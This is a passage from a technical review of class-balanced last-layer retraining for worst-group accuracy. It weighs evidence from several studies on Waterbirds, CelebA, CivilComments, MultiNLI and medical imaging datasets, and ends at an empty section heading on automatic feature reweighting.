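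The strong effect on CivilComments doesn't necessarily contradict the flat curve that LaBonte and colleagues found there, because the two teams made different groups rare. Hill and colleagues reduced toxic comments without an identity and neutral comments with one, which strengthens the usual association between identity and toxicity instead of reversing it. They also used a much higher learning rate for the refit.

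### What the correlations measure

Hill and colleagues support their conclusion with Pearson correlations between worst-group accuracy (WGA) after ordinary training and WGA after retraining. Each column of the table corresponds to one group ratio in the retraining set, except the last, which gives the mean of each row.

| Dataset | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
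| Waterbirds | 0.915 | 0.950 | 0.961 | 0.937 | 0.898 | 0.932 |
| CelebA | 0.793 | 0.929 | 0.348 | 0.820 | 0.834 | 0.745 |
| CivilComments | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| MultiNLI | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.786 | 0.823 | 0.871 | 0.795 |

These correlations are high, but it is not obvious what they are evidence for. Neither of the correlated quantities is a group ratio. Each column fixes the group ratio of the retraining set, so the ratio of the *training* set apparently varies within each correlation. If so, the first CivilComments value describes five networks trained at different group ratios and all refitted on equally skewed data. The networks with higher WGA before the refit also had higher WGA after it.

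That would show that balance in the original training still matters after retraining, which is nearly the opposite of what Hill and colleagues want to establish. If the balance of the retraining set alone determined WGA, all five networks would reach about the same WGA, and any correlation across them would reflect only noise.

Other descriptions of the calculation do not settle the matter. In the 2025 workshop version, Hill and colleagues say they computed the correlation "while keeping group ratios fixed in the comparison". If they fixed both ratios, only the three random seeds would vary, and a high correlation would mean that training runs that did well by chance also did well after the refit. *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a thesis by one of the paper's co-authors, describes the correlation as one between WGA and the group balance of the held-out set. That correlation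 would support the claim directly, but the table reports a different one.

Each correlation is also computed from only five points, so a coefficient has to exceed 0.878 to be significant at the 5% level. All the values for Waterbirds and CivilComments exceed that, but only one of the five for CelebA does, and none for MultiNLI. The 95% confidence interval for CelebA's 0.348 runs from about −0.8 to 0.9, so its gap from the neighboring values, 0.929 and 0.820, could be due to chance. Counting the three seeds separately would give 15 points but still only five ratios. The values in a row aren't independent either, because every column uses the same ordinarily trained networks.

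A correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect, so tiny but regular changes can produce a coefficient near 1. Hill and colleagues describe average accuracy as remarkably stable across group ratios, yet the coefficients they calculated for it on MultiNLI are between 0.966 and 0.976, higher than any of the WGA coefficients on that dataset.

The workshop version reported correlations above 0.99 on both CelebA and CivilComments. In the journal version, published in 2026, Hill and colleagues report an average correlation of about 0.75 on CelebA. The main finding does not depend on the correlations, and the direct comparisons between retrained and ordinarily trained networks are much better evidence.

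### From group balance to class balancing

Hill and colleagues argue that CB-LLR works by making group sizes more equal, since class balancing has this effect and group balance in the retraining set raises WGA. Their ratio experiment supports only the claim that group balance raises WGA. How much class balancing evens out the groups can be calculated from the group sizes, and it varies widely between datasets.

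The conclusion also requires assuming that a more equal mix of groups helps in the same way however it comes about. Neither experiment tested this, because both changed only the mix of groups within each class, and class balancing does not change that mix.

A refit on CelebA could test whether a group's accuracy depends only on its own share of the data. Class balancing raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9% by giving the whole blond class more weight. A second refit could reach the same 2.9% by keeping blond people at 14.9% of the total and shifting weight from blond women to blond men. If only the group's own share matters, the two refits should be equally accurate on blond men. An ideal classifier, however, would be more accurate on them with class balancing, which also reduces the weight of non-blond men and so leaves blond men a log-odds handicap of −2.1 instead of −2.7.

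LaBonte and colleagues changed only the class balance between their balanced and unbalanced refits, so class balancing must cause the large gains on CelebA and CivilComments, but this comparison doesn't show how.

The pattern across datasets is also what implicit group balancing predicts. The table below compares two effects of class balancing, the share of the held-out data's group imbalance that it removes and the share of the WGA gap between an unbalanced refit and DFR that it closes. Imbalance is again the share of weight that would have to move to make all groups equal.

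| Dataset | Group imbalance removed | WGA gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0% | 2% |
| CelebA | 35% | 71% |
| CivilComments | 73% | 94% |
| Waterbirds | 100% | all |

The order is the same in both columns, but a moved threshold would also produce this order, because correcting for class size helps most where the classes are unequal and the spurious association is weak. These four datasets therefore can't distinguish between the explanations.

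Hill and colleagues also ran a less direct test. Upsampling or upweighting the rare class while training a whole network can sharply reduce WGA. They reasoned that if class balancing partly balances the groups, doing the same with groups should have a similar effect, and it did on CelebA and CivilComments. This only mildly supports their idea, because both kinds of balancing make a network train heavily on the same few rare examples, and overfitting to those examples could explain both drops.

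There is also evidence that group proportions don't fully determine worst-group accuracy (WGA). LaBonte and colleagues compared SELF, their method of selecting retraining examples, with a baseline that took at most 500 held-out examples at random and adjusted the existing last layer on class-balanced batches. On CelebA, this baseline reached a WGA of 80.2%, compared with 73.7% for CB-LLR, although the expected group shares were the same. The baseline's WGA varied by 6.4 points between runs, so the difference is uncertain.

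Results with deliberately selected examples are stronger evidence that WGA does not simply follow group balance. On CelebA, one version of SELF reached 84% WGA even though only 2% of the selected examples were blond men. On CivilComments, selecting the comments that the network had misclassified made the worst group 51% of the retraining set, but WGA was only 64%. These are not clean comparisons with CB-LLR, because SELF uses group labels to choose its settings and does not start from a fresh last layer. Still, LaBonte and colleagues conclude that WGA probably depends on which examples are in the retraining set as well as how many come from each group.

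## How much of the gain comes from a weak starting model?

LaBonte and colleagues measured the "free lunch" against a network they had trained entirely on class-balanced batches. Hill and colleagues object that this network was a weak baseline. They argue that class-balanced sampling damages networks on CelebA and CivilComments, and that most of the refit's gain comes from repairing that damage. If they are right, a network trained with a better balancing method should do about as well without a refit as CB-LLR does.

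### Class balancing without a refit

Idrissi and colleagues tested class balancing without a second stage. They compared seven ways of training the whole network and tuned them equally, trying 50 random combinations of settings on every dataset and running each combination five times. They chose the combination and stopping point with the best validation WGA, which requires group labels. The table gives the resulting test WGA. The last column shows how far the mean fell when they chose by average validation accuracy instead, which requires no group labels.

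| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean | Change if chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | −15.6 |
| JTT | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 | −19.7 |
| Class upsampling | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | −13.1 |
| Class subsetting | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 | −24.4 |
| Group upsampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | −17.2 |
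| Group subsetting | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | −10.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | −14.9 |

Among the four methods that train without group labels, class upsampling had the best mean, 76.2% against 73.5% for ordinary training. It also beat JTT in about half the training time. The lead over ordinary training is small, though. By Idrissi and colleagues' own significance test, these four methods perform alike on every dataset, except that class subsetting does worse on CivilComments. (The CivilComments figures are probably for the 16-group version. Group DRO has 69.9% here, but LaBonte and colleagues list 80.4% for it on the merged version.)

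The result for ordinary training (ERM) on CelebA matters more for judging CB-LLR. Idrissi and colleagues reached 79.7% without balancing, while LaBonte and colleagues got 44.1% from the same type of network with standard settings. One clear difference is weight decay, the penalty on large weights. The five best combinations of settings for ERM all used a weight decay of 0.1, and LaBonte and colleagues used 0.0001. The tuned network is six points ahead of CB-LLR's 73.7%, so tuning ERM can eliminate a 30-point gain over ERM.

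But that tuning depends on group labels. When settings are chosen by average accuracy instead, mean WGA drops to 57.9% for ordinary training and to 63.1% for class upsampling, which is slightly better than group upsampling (61.2%). So in this comparison, group labels helped more in choosing the settings than in training.

Average accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a network because it can favor the wrong decision threshold. On CelebA, the threshold that Seo and Han found best for the worst group lowered average accuracy, so choosing by average accuracy tends to exclude networks with that threshold. Choosing by WGA among 50 combinations and dozens of stopping points may partly select for a threshold that happens to work well for blond men. Idrissi and colleagues did not test this, but it would help explain how ordinary training could reach 79.7% without balancing.

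### Why long training undoes class balancing

Idrissi and colleagues also found that, with class upsampling, WGA peaked early in training and then declined. On CelebA, where they trained for 60 passes through the data, the five best class-upsampling runs reached their best point after 14 passes on average, compared with 37 for ordinary training. When the researchers disallowed early stopping and strong weight decay, class upsampling lost 6.5 points of mean WGA, while group subsetting lost only 1.5.

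In their 2024 paper, LaBonte and colleagues trained networks with standard settings, without careful tuning or early stopping, until the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. They used ConvNeXt-V2 Base, a recent convolutional network with 88 million parameters, for the images and BERT for the comments. On CelebA and CivilComments, class upsampling and class upweighting raised WGA at first, but by the end of training it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues call this "catastrophic collapse", and they also saw it on CelebA with a ResNet and a Swin Transformer.

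They believe the cause is overfitting to the minority group within the smaller class. The sampling rates make this plausible for CelebA. Over 20 passes, class upsampling draws each blond photograph about 67 times and each non-blond photograph about 12 times. Only 1,387 of the blond photographs show men, so the network could easily memorize them instead of learning what blond hair looks like on a man.

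The explanation fits CivilComments less well. The minority group in its toxic class has 12,731 comments, 42% of the class. In LaBonte and colleagues' earlier experiments, the worst group was the majority group in that class, toxic comments that mention an identity. If overfitting is the cause, it must affect the whole toxic class.

A second explanation is that the class weights lose their effect once a network fits its training examples, as they seem to in a refit on seen data. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) describes two extremes in earlier theory. Weighting the loss is optimal when there is far more data than parameters, but it fails to equalize accuracy across the classes when there are so many parameters that the classes become separable. A large network trained to completion is close to the second extreme, so its threshold could drift back toward favoring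 the common class. That would explain why WGA ends up near the level of unbalanced training.

Both explanations start from a network that fits its training examples too closely, and both may be right. Shifting the threshold of a collapsed network could separate them. If that restored WGA, the network would still have the information it needs to recognize the worst group. Seo and Han's result for a class-upweighted CelebA network doesn't settle this, because that network had not collapsed before they shifted its threshold.

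Hill and colleagues found another case that favors overfitting as the explanation. When they upweighted groups instead of classes, WGA also collapsed on MultiNLI, where the largest group is 44 times the size of the smallest but the classes are equal in size, so a collapse does not require unequal classes.

### Subsetting and mixture balancing

Subsetting avoids the repetition by discarding data from the larger class. Whether this helps depends on what the larger class contains. On CelebA, subsetting keeps every blond man and cuts the non-blond photographs from 138,503 to 24,267, which still leaves large groups of about 12,500 women and 11,700 men. On Waterbirds, the larger class includes a small group, landbirds on water, and subsetting leaves only about 56 of them. LaBonte and colleagues accordingly found that subsetting raised WGA on CelebA but lowered it on Waterbirds.

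Idrissi and colleagues advised against class subsetting, suggesting that it may discard most of the worst group by chance. This explanation works for Waterbirds but not so well for CivilComments, where their WGA for subsetting was lowest. In CivilComments, subsetting keeps all the toxic comments and about 11,600 of the neutral comments that mention an identity. Chance losses would matter only if the worst group were one of the narrower neutral groups in the 16-group version.

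The two teams also rank the methods differently on CelebA. With tuning, class upsampling (82.9%) beat subsetting (79.9%), which did no better than ordinary training. Without tuning, subsetting was the best method LaBonte and colleagues tried. This makes sense if early stopping keeps upsampling from collapsing, and it means that subsetting is safer on such data for anyone who cannot tell when to stop training.

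LaBonte and colleagues proposed *mixture balancing* as a compromise. It has two steps:

1. Discard data from the larger class at random until the class ratio falls to a chosen value, such as 2:1.
2. Train on what remains, with upsampling to make the batches class-balanced.

A ratio of 1:1 is ordinary subsetting, and keeping the original ratio is ordinary upsampling. On Waterbirds, a ratio of 2:1 keeps about 111 of the landbirds on water, compared with 56 under subsetting, and draws each waterbird twice as often as each landbird, compared with 3.3 times as often under upsampling. This gave a WGA of 81.1%, better than any of the three standard methods. On CivilComments, a ratio of 3:1 was best, at 77.6%. On CelebA, nothing beat plain subsetting, at 74.1%, though a mixture made the collapse less severe. Sampling the classes at 2:1 from the full dataset, without subsetting first, leaves the batches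 unbalanced and did worse.

The best ratio differs between datasets, so someone has to choose it. LaBonte and colleagues tried choosing by *worst-class accuracy*, the lowest accuracy on any class, which requires no group labels. They ended up with the same method as they would have using validation WGA on all three datasets. This is more encouraging than the large losses that Idrissi and colleagues found when choosing by average accuracy, but LaBonte and colleagues had an easier task because they were choosing among a few ways to balance the classes, not among 50 combinations of settings and every possible stopping point.

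The choice of class balancing also affects how much a larger network helps. LaBonte and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-V2 networks with 3.4 to 88 million parameters and BERT models with 4 to 109 million. With suitable class balancing, larger models generally had higher WGA. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, WGA stayed flat or fell, most severely on CivilComments. In the figures Zhang gives for these experiments, mixture balancing raised WGA on Waterbirds from 69.2% for the smallest ConvNeXt-V2 to 81.1% for the largest, while scaling up without balancing could lower WGA by more than ten points.

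ResNets on CelebA are an exception, because balancing raised WGA at every size but did not increase the advantage of larger models. MultiNLI is another, because larger models helped greatly even though the classes were already equal. LaBonte and colleagues point out that BERT does not fit the MultiNLI training set perfectly at any size, so memorization may matter more here than class balance.

### The "free lunch" against stronger networks

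To compare the "free lunch" with better networks, the table sets the original figures beside two stronger results for class-balanced training without a refit. The third row comes from earlier work that LaBonte and colleagues list in their 2023 paper, and the fourth is the best result from their 2024 paper.

| Method | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Class upsampling, the original comparison | 66.3 | 60.2 |
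| 95/5 split with a class-balanced refit | 74.1 | 80.7 |
| Class upsampling, stopped early | 76.8 | 78.9 |
| Best class balancing, no early stopping | 74.1 | 77.6 |

On CivilComments, the refit beats the original baseline by 20.5 points but the early-stopped network by only 1.8. On CelebA, its 7.8-point gain disappears when it is compared with either alternative. Hill and colleagues' objection is therefore well supported, at least for the size of the gain.

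The comparison is rough because the early-stopped CelebA result has a standard deviation of 7.7 points, and the CelebA figure in the last row comes from a ConvNeXt-V2 instead of a ResNet-50. More importantly, the early-stopped networks' settings were chosen using group labels, while the 95/5 split used none. LaBonte and colleagues' original comparison was fair for an engineer who has no group labels, upsamples the classes and trains for the usual time.

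"Damaged" is also a little strong for the original CelebA network, which was not as good as it could have been but still much better than a network trained without balancing. On CivilComments, where upsampling had made no clear difference, the network lacked most of the gain that class balancing can bring.

### Every pairing of training and refit

To test their objection, Hill and colleagues trained networks without balancing or with subsetting, upsampling or upweighting, then refitted the last layer of each network in the same four ways, giving 16 pairings per dataset. For comparison, they trained networks with each kind of balancing on all the data, including the part otherwise held out, and did not refit them. The held-out data had the same group proportions as the training data, even on Waterbirds.

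A class-balanced refit could bring a badly balanced network up to the WGA of the best class-balanced one. On CelebA, for example, the upweighted network did very poorly, but a class-balanced refit brought its WGA within one standard deviation of the best network without a refit, which was trained with subsetting. In Zhang's description of the same results, ordinary training with the best class balancing matches last-layer retraining. Results were similar with a Swin Transformer on the two image datasets.

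This is strong evidence that the collapse leaves the features largely intact. If overfitting had destroyed the information that distinguishes a blond man from other men, a linear layer could not have recovered it. The result extends what Kang and colleagues found for rare classes by showing that even a network that balancing has made worse can have good features.

In three cases the refit did better than every network without one, by at least one standard deviation:

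- subsetting in training and upweighting in the refit, on CelebA
- upsampling in training and subsetting in the refit, on CivilComments
- upweighting in training and upsampling in the refit, on CivilComments

Hill and colleagues suggest that the particular examples in the held-out data may explain these advantages, but chance is a simpler possible explanation. The three datasets with unequal classes give 36 pairings with a class-balanced refit, and each result is a mean of three runs. Two equally good methods would differ by a full standard deviation in a given direction at least one time in ten, so three such cases are not surprising. Hill and colleagues also show these results only as a bar chart, without the numbers, so it is hard to tell how large the advantages were.

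### What the refit repairs

Hill and colleagues attribute the recovery to the simplicity of the refit, which trains only a linear layer on fixed features and so avoids the instability of training a whole network. This can't be the full explanation, because LaBonte and colleagues' refit on seen data was just as simple but barely changed WGA. The examples must also be new to the network. Stromberg and colleagues accordingly treat last-layer retraining as a separate regime in which the data are unseen but limited.

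The weak-baseline argument is also hard to reconcile with Hill and colleagues' main claim. They attribute the success of CB-LLR to better group balance in the held-out data, but in the "free lunch" test the group shares were the same in training and in the refit. If the network was weak because it had overfitted, the refit helped by undoing that overfitting. Implicit group balancing can still explain why a class-balanced refit beats an unbalanced one, which is a separate comparison.

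CB-LLR remains useful mainly because it is stable and takes little compute. When training a whole network, the best kind of class balancing depends on the dataset, and a poor choice can cancel the benefit. The choice hardly matters when only the last layer is retrained, and Hill and colleagues report that any of the three methods can then recover the best class-balanced WGA. Retraining only the last layer also removes the need to find the right moment to stop training, which is difficult without group labels.

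Refitting the last layer can take much less computation than tuning a whole network. Idrissi and colleagues made 250 training runs per method on each dataset to find their best settings, whereas LaBonte and colleagues trained one network with fixed settings and refitted its last layer. The tuned networks can still be better, as on CelebA, where class upsampling reached 82.9%. Hill and colleagues used fixed settings throughout, so their experiment does not show whether refitting would improve networks tuned as extensively as Idrissi and colleagues' were.

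Class balancing changes almost nothing on MultiNLI, so the refit has nothing to correct there. Hill and colleagues found that ordinary training on all the data had a higher WGA on this dataset than every version of the refit. An engineer whose classes are already equal in size therefore has little reason to hold data back for CB-LLR.

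## When can class balance stand in for group balance?

Class balancing replaces group balancing completely on Waterbirds and not at all on MultiNLI. The group counts of the retraining sets explain most of this difference. (The shares, fractions and error margins below are new calculations from published counts and accuracies.)

### How much of the gap class balancing closes

Let $U$, $C$ and $D$ be the worst-group accuracies of an unbalanced refit, CB-LLR and DFR. The fraction of the gap that class balancing closes is

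$$F=\frac{C-U}{D-U}$$

On CelebA, this is $(73.7-41.9)/(87.0-41.9)$, or 71%. A value of 100% would mean that group labels added nothing. LaBonte and colleagues also balanced both classes and groups by subsetting instead of upsampling, which gives a second estimate.

| Dataset | $F$, upsampling | Standard error | $F$, subsetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 105% | 16 | 114% |
| CivilComments | 94% | 4 | 105% |
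| CelebA | 71% | 4 | 71% |
| MultiNLI | 2% | 14 | −3% |

The standard errors treat the three runs of each method as independent. They are large for Waterbirds and MultiNLI because the unbalanced refit and DFR are only four to six points apart on those datasets. Waterbirds and MultiNLI still differ clearly from each other, and the CelebA figure hardly depends on how the balancing is done.

The next table shows how class balancing affects the groups that LaBonte and colleagues found performed worst under ordinary training. It uses counts from the validation sets, which supplied the retraining data.

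| Dataset | Worst group | Unbalanced share | Multiplied by | Class-balanced share | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird, land | 11.1% | 2.25 | 25.0% | 25% |
| | landbird, water | 38.9% | 0.64 | 25.0% | 25% |
| CivilComments | toxic, identity | 6.5% | 4.47 | 29.1% | 25% |
| CelebA | blond, male | 0.9% | 3.25 | 3.0% | 25% |
| MultiNLI | entailment, negation | 0.7% | 1.00 | 0.7% | 16.7% |
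| | neither, negation | 1.0% | 1.00 | 1.0% | 16.7% |

Balancing the classes also balances the groups in the Waterbirds validation set. It nearly does so in CivilComments, where 58% of toxic comments mention an identity and 42% don't. In CelebA, blond men still have only an eighth of an equal group share after class balancing, and in MultiNLI, balancing the classes doesn't change any group's share.

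The shares predict the order of the datasets correctly, but not the size of the gains. Class balancing moves the share of blond men only 9% of the way to an equal share, yet it closes 71% of the accuracy gap. Log-odds give a closer but still low estimate, since class balancing removes 45% of the handicap that blond men have in an ideal classifier. On CivilComments, the shares predict the wrong worst group. The larger group in one class has the lowest accuracy, presumably because its comments are harder to classify.

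The benchmark results fit this account but can't prove it. Four datasets would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in 24, and the explanation came after the results. Each accuracy is also a mean of three runs, and a shift in the decision threshold would produce the same order.

### The conditions

Let the worst group make up a fraction $q$ of its class, and let that class make up a fraction $p$ of the data. With $K$ classes and $M$ groups in each, class balancing changes the group's share from $pq$ to $q/K$, while an equal share would be $1/(KM)$. Two conditions follow:

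- The worst group's share rises only if $p<1/K$, which means that its class is rarer than average.
- The share ends up near an equal one only if $q$ is close to $1/M$, which means that the class is split fairly evenly.

MultiNLI does not meet the first condition, and CelebA does not meet the second. Both conditions apply to the retraining set, not the whole dataset. Waterbirds meets them only in its validation set, which is consistent with the lack of any gain from retraining on part of its training set.

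Class balancing also can't help a group that is absent from the retraining set, because its share stays at zero.

The first condition can also fail more harmfully, when the worst group belongs to a common class. For example, a retraining set might have 600 cows, with 570 on grass and 30 on sand, and 400 camels, split evenly between grass and sand. The accuracies below come from the same toy calculation as the earlier ones for blond men.

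| Group | Images | Unbalanced share | Class-balanced share | Accuracy, unbalanced | Accuracy, class-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow, grass | 570 | 57.0% | 47.5% | 96.8% | 95.7% |
| cow, sand | 30 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 80.7% | 76.8% |
| camel, grass | 200 | 20.0% | 25.0% | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| camel, sand | 200 | 20.0% | 25.0% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

Cows on sand start with the lowest accuracy of the four groups, and class balancing lowers it further, whereas group balancing would bring all four groups to 93.3%. Yet class balancing makes the group weights more equal overall, reducing the share of total weight that would have to move to equalize them from 32% to 22.5%. An intervention can therefore implicitly balance the groups overall and still lower worst-group accuracy.

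### Medical images and other datasets

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, four of them medical. They distinguish four ways in which the mix of groups can differ between training and testing:

- *Spurious correlation*: an attribute goes with a class in training but not in testing.
- *Class imbalance*: some classes are rare in training.
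- *Attribute imbalance*: some values of the attribute are rare in training, whatever the class.
- *Attribute generalization*: some groups are missing from training altogether.

Real datasets often combine several of these, so Yang and colleagues assigned each dataset to its dominant type. They then measured how much balancing the last layer changes WGA compared with ordinary training. The average gain was 11.9 points for class imbalance, 8.1 for spurious correlation and zero for attribute imbalance. For attribute generalization, WGA fell by an average of 0.4 points.

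Waterbirds and CelebA have unequal classes as well as a spurious correlation, which may explain why class balancing helps on them even though it leaves the association between class and attribute in place. MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which cats are more often indoors, has a spurious correlation but nearly equal classes. Class balancing produced no gain on it, as the first condition predicts.

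When group labels are missing, the group-balancing methods in this benchmark balance classes instead, so DFR becomes CB-LLR. The table shows its effect on MetaShift and the medical datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Rarer class | WGA, ERM | WGA, class-balanced refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | any disease, from a chest X-ray | 10% | 41.7 | 75.8 |
| CXRMultisite | pneumonia, from a chest X-ray | 1.5% | 50.1 | 60.8 |
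| MIMICNotes | death, from clinical notes | 10% | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR | any disease, from a chest X-ray | 40% | 68.6 | 67.1 |
| MetaShift | cat or dog | 44% | 82.1 | 81.4 |

CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR make a good comparison because Yang and colleagues prepared them in the same way, with the same task and the same six attributes (three categories of race for each of two genders). Class-balanced refitting raised WGA by 34 points on CheXpert, where the classes are very unequal, and slightly lowered it on MIMIC-CXR, where they are only mildly unequal.

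MIMICNotes shows that a rare class is not enough to guarantee a gain. Its classes are as unequal as those of CheXpert, but the original network already got 80% of its worst group right, so it had much less bias against the rare class to correct. (The older class-balanced refit of Kang and colleagues gained three points there.)

CheXpert also shows that the second condition is too strict. The rarest combination of race and gender covers only about 3% of patients. In the rare class, class balancing gives that group about 1.5% of the total weight, whereas an equal share would be 8.3%. If even groups were essential, class balancing should fall well short of group balancing on CheXpert, as it does on CelebA, but it does not.

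On CheXpert, Yang and colleagues refitted the last layers of 11 pretrained image networks, including vision transformers and networks pretrained on pairs of images and text. Using group labels did not improve mean worst-group accuracy (WGA), which was 72.1% without them and 71.5% with them. On Waterbirds, the same networks averaged 85.4% without group labels and 85.3% with them.

Once the classes are balanced, only the spurious term is left in a group's log-odds handicap. That term is zero whenever the attribute is equally common in both classes, whether it makes up half of each class or only a small part. Race and gender are almost unrelated to the label in CheXpert, so a small group of patients has no particular disadvantage after class balancing. But in CelebA, men are much rarer in the blond class than in the non-blond class, so the spurious term remains.

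On CheXpert, class balancing helps as much as group balancing, even though it leaves the groups very unequal in size. This is evidence against the claim that CB-LLR works by balancing groups, and it favors the explanation that CB-LLR works by moving the threshold. However, this is only one dataset, and the smallest group may not be the one with the lowest accuracy.

CXRMultisite is the opposite case. Its makers drew 90% of the pneumonia patients from one hospital and 90% of the healthy patients from another, so the odds ratio between class and hospital is 81. Class balancing helps because pneumonia is so rare, but worst-group accuracy is only 60.8%. A strong shortcut would explain this, although pneumonia may also be hard to see in X-rays.

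### The answer depends on which groups count

Yang and colleagues also tested three of the usual benchmarks with and without group labels.

| Dataset | ERM | Refit balanced by class | Refit balanced by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 73.7 | 90.4 |
| CivilComments, separate identities | 63.2 | 64.4 | 69.6 |

The Waterbirds and CelebA results agree well with those of LaBonte and colleagues. On CivilComments, however, group labels add 5.2 points, compared with 1.4 in the earlier experiments, probably because Yang and colleagues used the version with separate identities. The smallest group in that version is 0.7% of the training data, compared with 4.7% in the merged version, and the identities may not be equally common in toxic and neutral comments.

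Some of the advantage in the last column comes from using group labels to choose settings. Ordinary training gained five points on CelebA from that choice alone, but only half a point on CivilComments. A further test with five language models supports the CivilComments result. Group labels added 5.5 to 7.3 points for four of them and almost nothing for GPT-2, which did badly with or without the labels.

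Class balance can therefore stand in for group balance when groups are defined by whether a comment mentions any identity, but it can fall short on the same comments when groups are defined by which identity each comment mentions.

### What remains once the classes are equal

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, studied coresets, small subsets meant to replace a full dataset in training. They balanced the classes in every subset as far as the data allowed, so that class imbalance would not obscure the effect of spurious correlations. In one comparison, which isolates the effect of group balance, they trained networks on a random 40% of each dataset and on a 40% subset that also balanced the groups.

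| Dataset | Random subset | Group-balanced subset | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars, two shortcuts | 16.8 | 50.4 | +33.6 |
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 83.3 | +25.1 |
| Colored MNIST | 62.0 | 84.4 | +22.4 |
| UrbanCars, background | 44.8 | 64.0 | +19.2 |
| CelebA | 58.9 | 71.1 | +12.2 |
| UrbanCars, nearby object | 52.0 | 61.6 | +9.6 |
| MetaShift | 73.8 | 78.5 | +4.7 |
| MultiNLI | 60.5 | 57.6 | −2.9 |
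| NICO, spurious version | 44.0 | 40.0 | −4.0 |
| CivilComments | 77.4 | 72.0 | −5.4 |

On seven of the ten datasets, group balancing gave a substantial further gain over class balancing. On MetaShift, group balancing helped even though class balancing did nothing. CivilComments also fits the account, since class balancing was already enough there. MultiNLI does not fit, because its groups are very uneven within classes and balancing them should have helped.

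These experiments trained whole networks, so they are only indirect evidence about retraining only the last layer. The balancing was also incomplete, because the full Waterbirds training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, far fewer than a quarter of the 1,918 images in a 40% subset.

Dharmasiri and colleagues also varied which examples they chose while keeping the number from each group fixed. In small subsets of Waterbirds and UrbanCars, choosing the hardest examples from each group gave WGA similar to or lower than choosing random ones. This is further evidence that group shares alone don't determine WGA.

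### Checks without group labels

Class labels are enough to test the first condition. If the classes are nearly equal in size in the retraining set, class balancing will do almost nothing. An engineer can also refit the last layer with and without class balancing and compare the predictions on new data. If the predictions hardly differ overall, a group can have gained much only if it is very small.

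The accuracy on each class is also informative, but mainly as a warning. A class's accuracy is an average over its groups, so WGA can never be higher than the accuracy on the worst class. A low figure proves that some group is doing badly. A high figure proves much less. If the accuracy on a class is $A$, a group that makes up a fraction $q$ of it has an accuracy of at least

$$1-\frac{1-A}{q}$$

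If a model is 95% accurate on a class, its accuracy on a group that makes up half of that class must be at least 90%. Its accuracy on a group that makes up only 6% of the class, as men do in the blond class, could be as low as 17%.

Worst-class accuracy is nevertheless a good way to choose when to stop training. Yang and colleagues compared it with the best possible choice, stopping at the highest test-set WGA. On average over the 12 datasets, WGA was 2.4 points lower than this best when training stopped at the highest worst-class accuracy, and 10.2 points lower when it stopped at the highest overall accuracy. On CheXpert the gaps were 0.4 and 30.9 points. Worst-class accuracy did less well on CelebA and CXRMultisite, with gaps of 5.0 and 6.9 points. Both datasets have a strong association between class and attribute, so choosing by class has the same problem as balancing by class.

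An engineer can also use class labels to measure one of the drawbacks, lower precision. *Precision* is the fraction of examples assigned to a class that belong to it. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher WGA tended to have lower precision on their worst class. On CelebA, for example, group-balanced DFR raised WGA from 62.6% to 90.4% but lowered worst-class precision from 76.4% to 63.2%. Class balancing also makes a classifier predict the rare class more often, so an engineer should check how many of those extra predictions are wrong.

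Without group labels, nobody can measure WGA, identify the worst group or tell whether the classes are split into groups in the same way. CheXpert and CelebA look similar from their class labels alone, since the rare class makes up 10% of CheXpert and 15% of CelebA. Yet adding group labels to a class-balanced refit gains nothing on CheXpert but 13 to 17 points on CelebA.

If someone already suspects an attribute, a small number of group labels can show whether class balance is an adequate substitute for group balance. In CelebA, labeling the gender of 200 random blond people and 200 others would turn up about 12 men among the blond people and 98 among the others. These counts give a log odds ratio of 2.7, with a standard error of about 0.3, which is enough to show that class balance will leave a large handicap. The same 400 labels would not help with an attribute that nobody had thought to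 record.

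## Can a model's errors reveal the groups that class labels hide?

Class balancing leaves the ratio between two groups in the same class unchanged, so a method that does better has to guess which examples belong to the minority group. The network's own mistakes are an obvious clue, since an ordinarily trained network fails most often on those examples. (The odds ratios, the effective shares and most of the other derived figures below are new calculations from published numbers.)

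### Why mistakes point to minority groups

Suppose a network bases nearly all its predictions on a shortcut, such as the background. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how many of its mistakes then fall on minority examples. Let $\rho$ be the fraction of the data in which the spurious attribute agrees with the class, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the network's prediction departs from the attribute. The network is wrong about a fraction $\epsilon$ of the majority examples and $1-\epsilon$ of the minority ones, so by Bayes' rule

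$$P(\text{minority}\mid\text{mistake})=\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

On Waterbirds, $\rho$ is 0.95. If $\epsilon$ is 0.02, 72% of the mistakes are on minority images, which make up 5% of the data. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, that share drops to 32%. The signal weakens quickly as the network makes other kinds of mistakes, because majority examples far outnumber minority ones.

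The JTT method, from *Just Train Twice* (2021), has to stop training its first network early, because a fully trained network makes almost no mistakes on its training set. Using held-out data avoids this problem.

### Automatic feature reweighting

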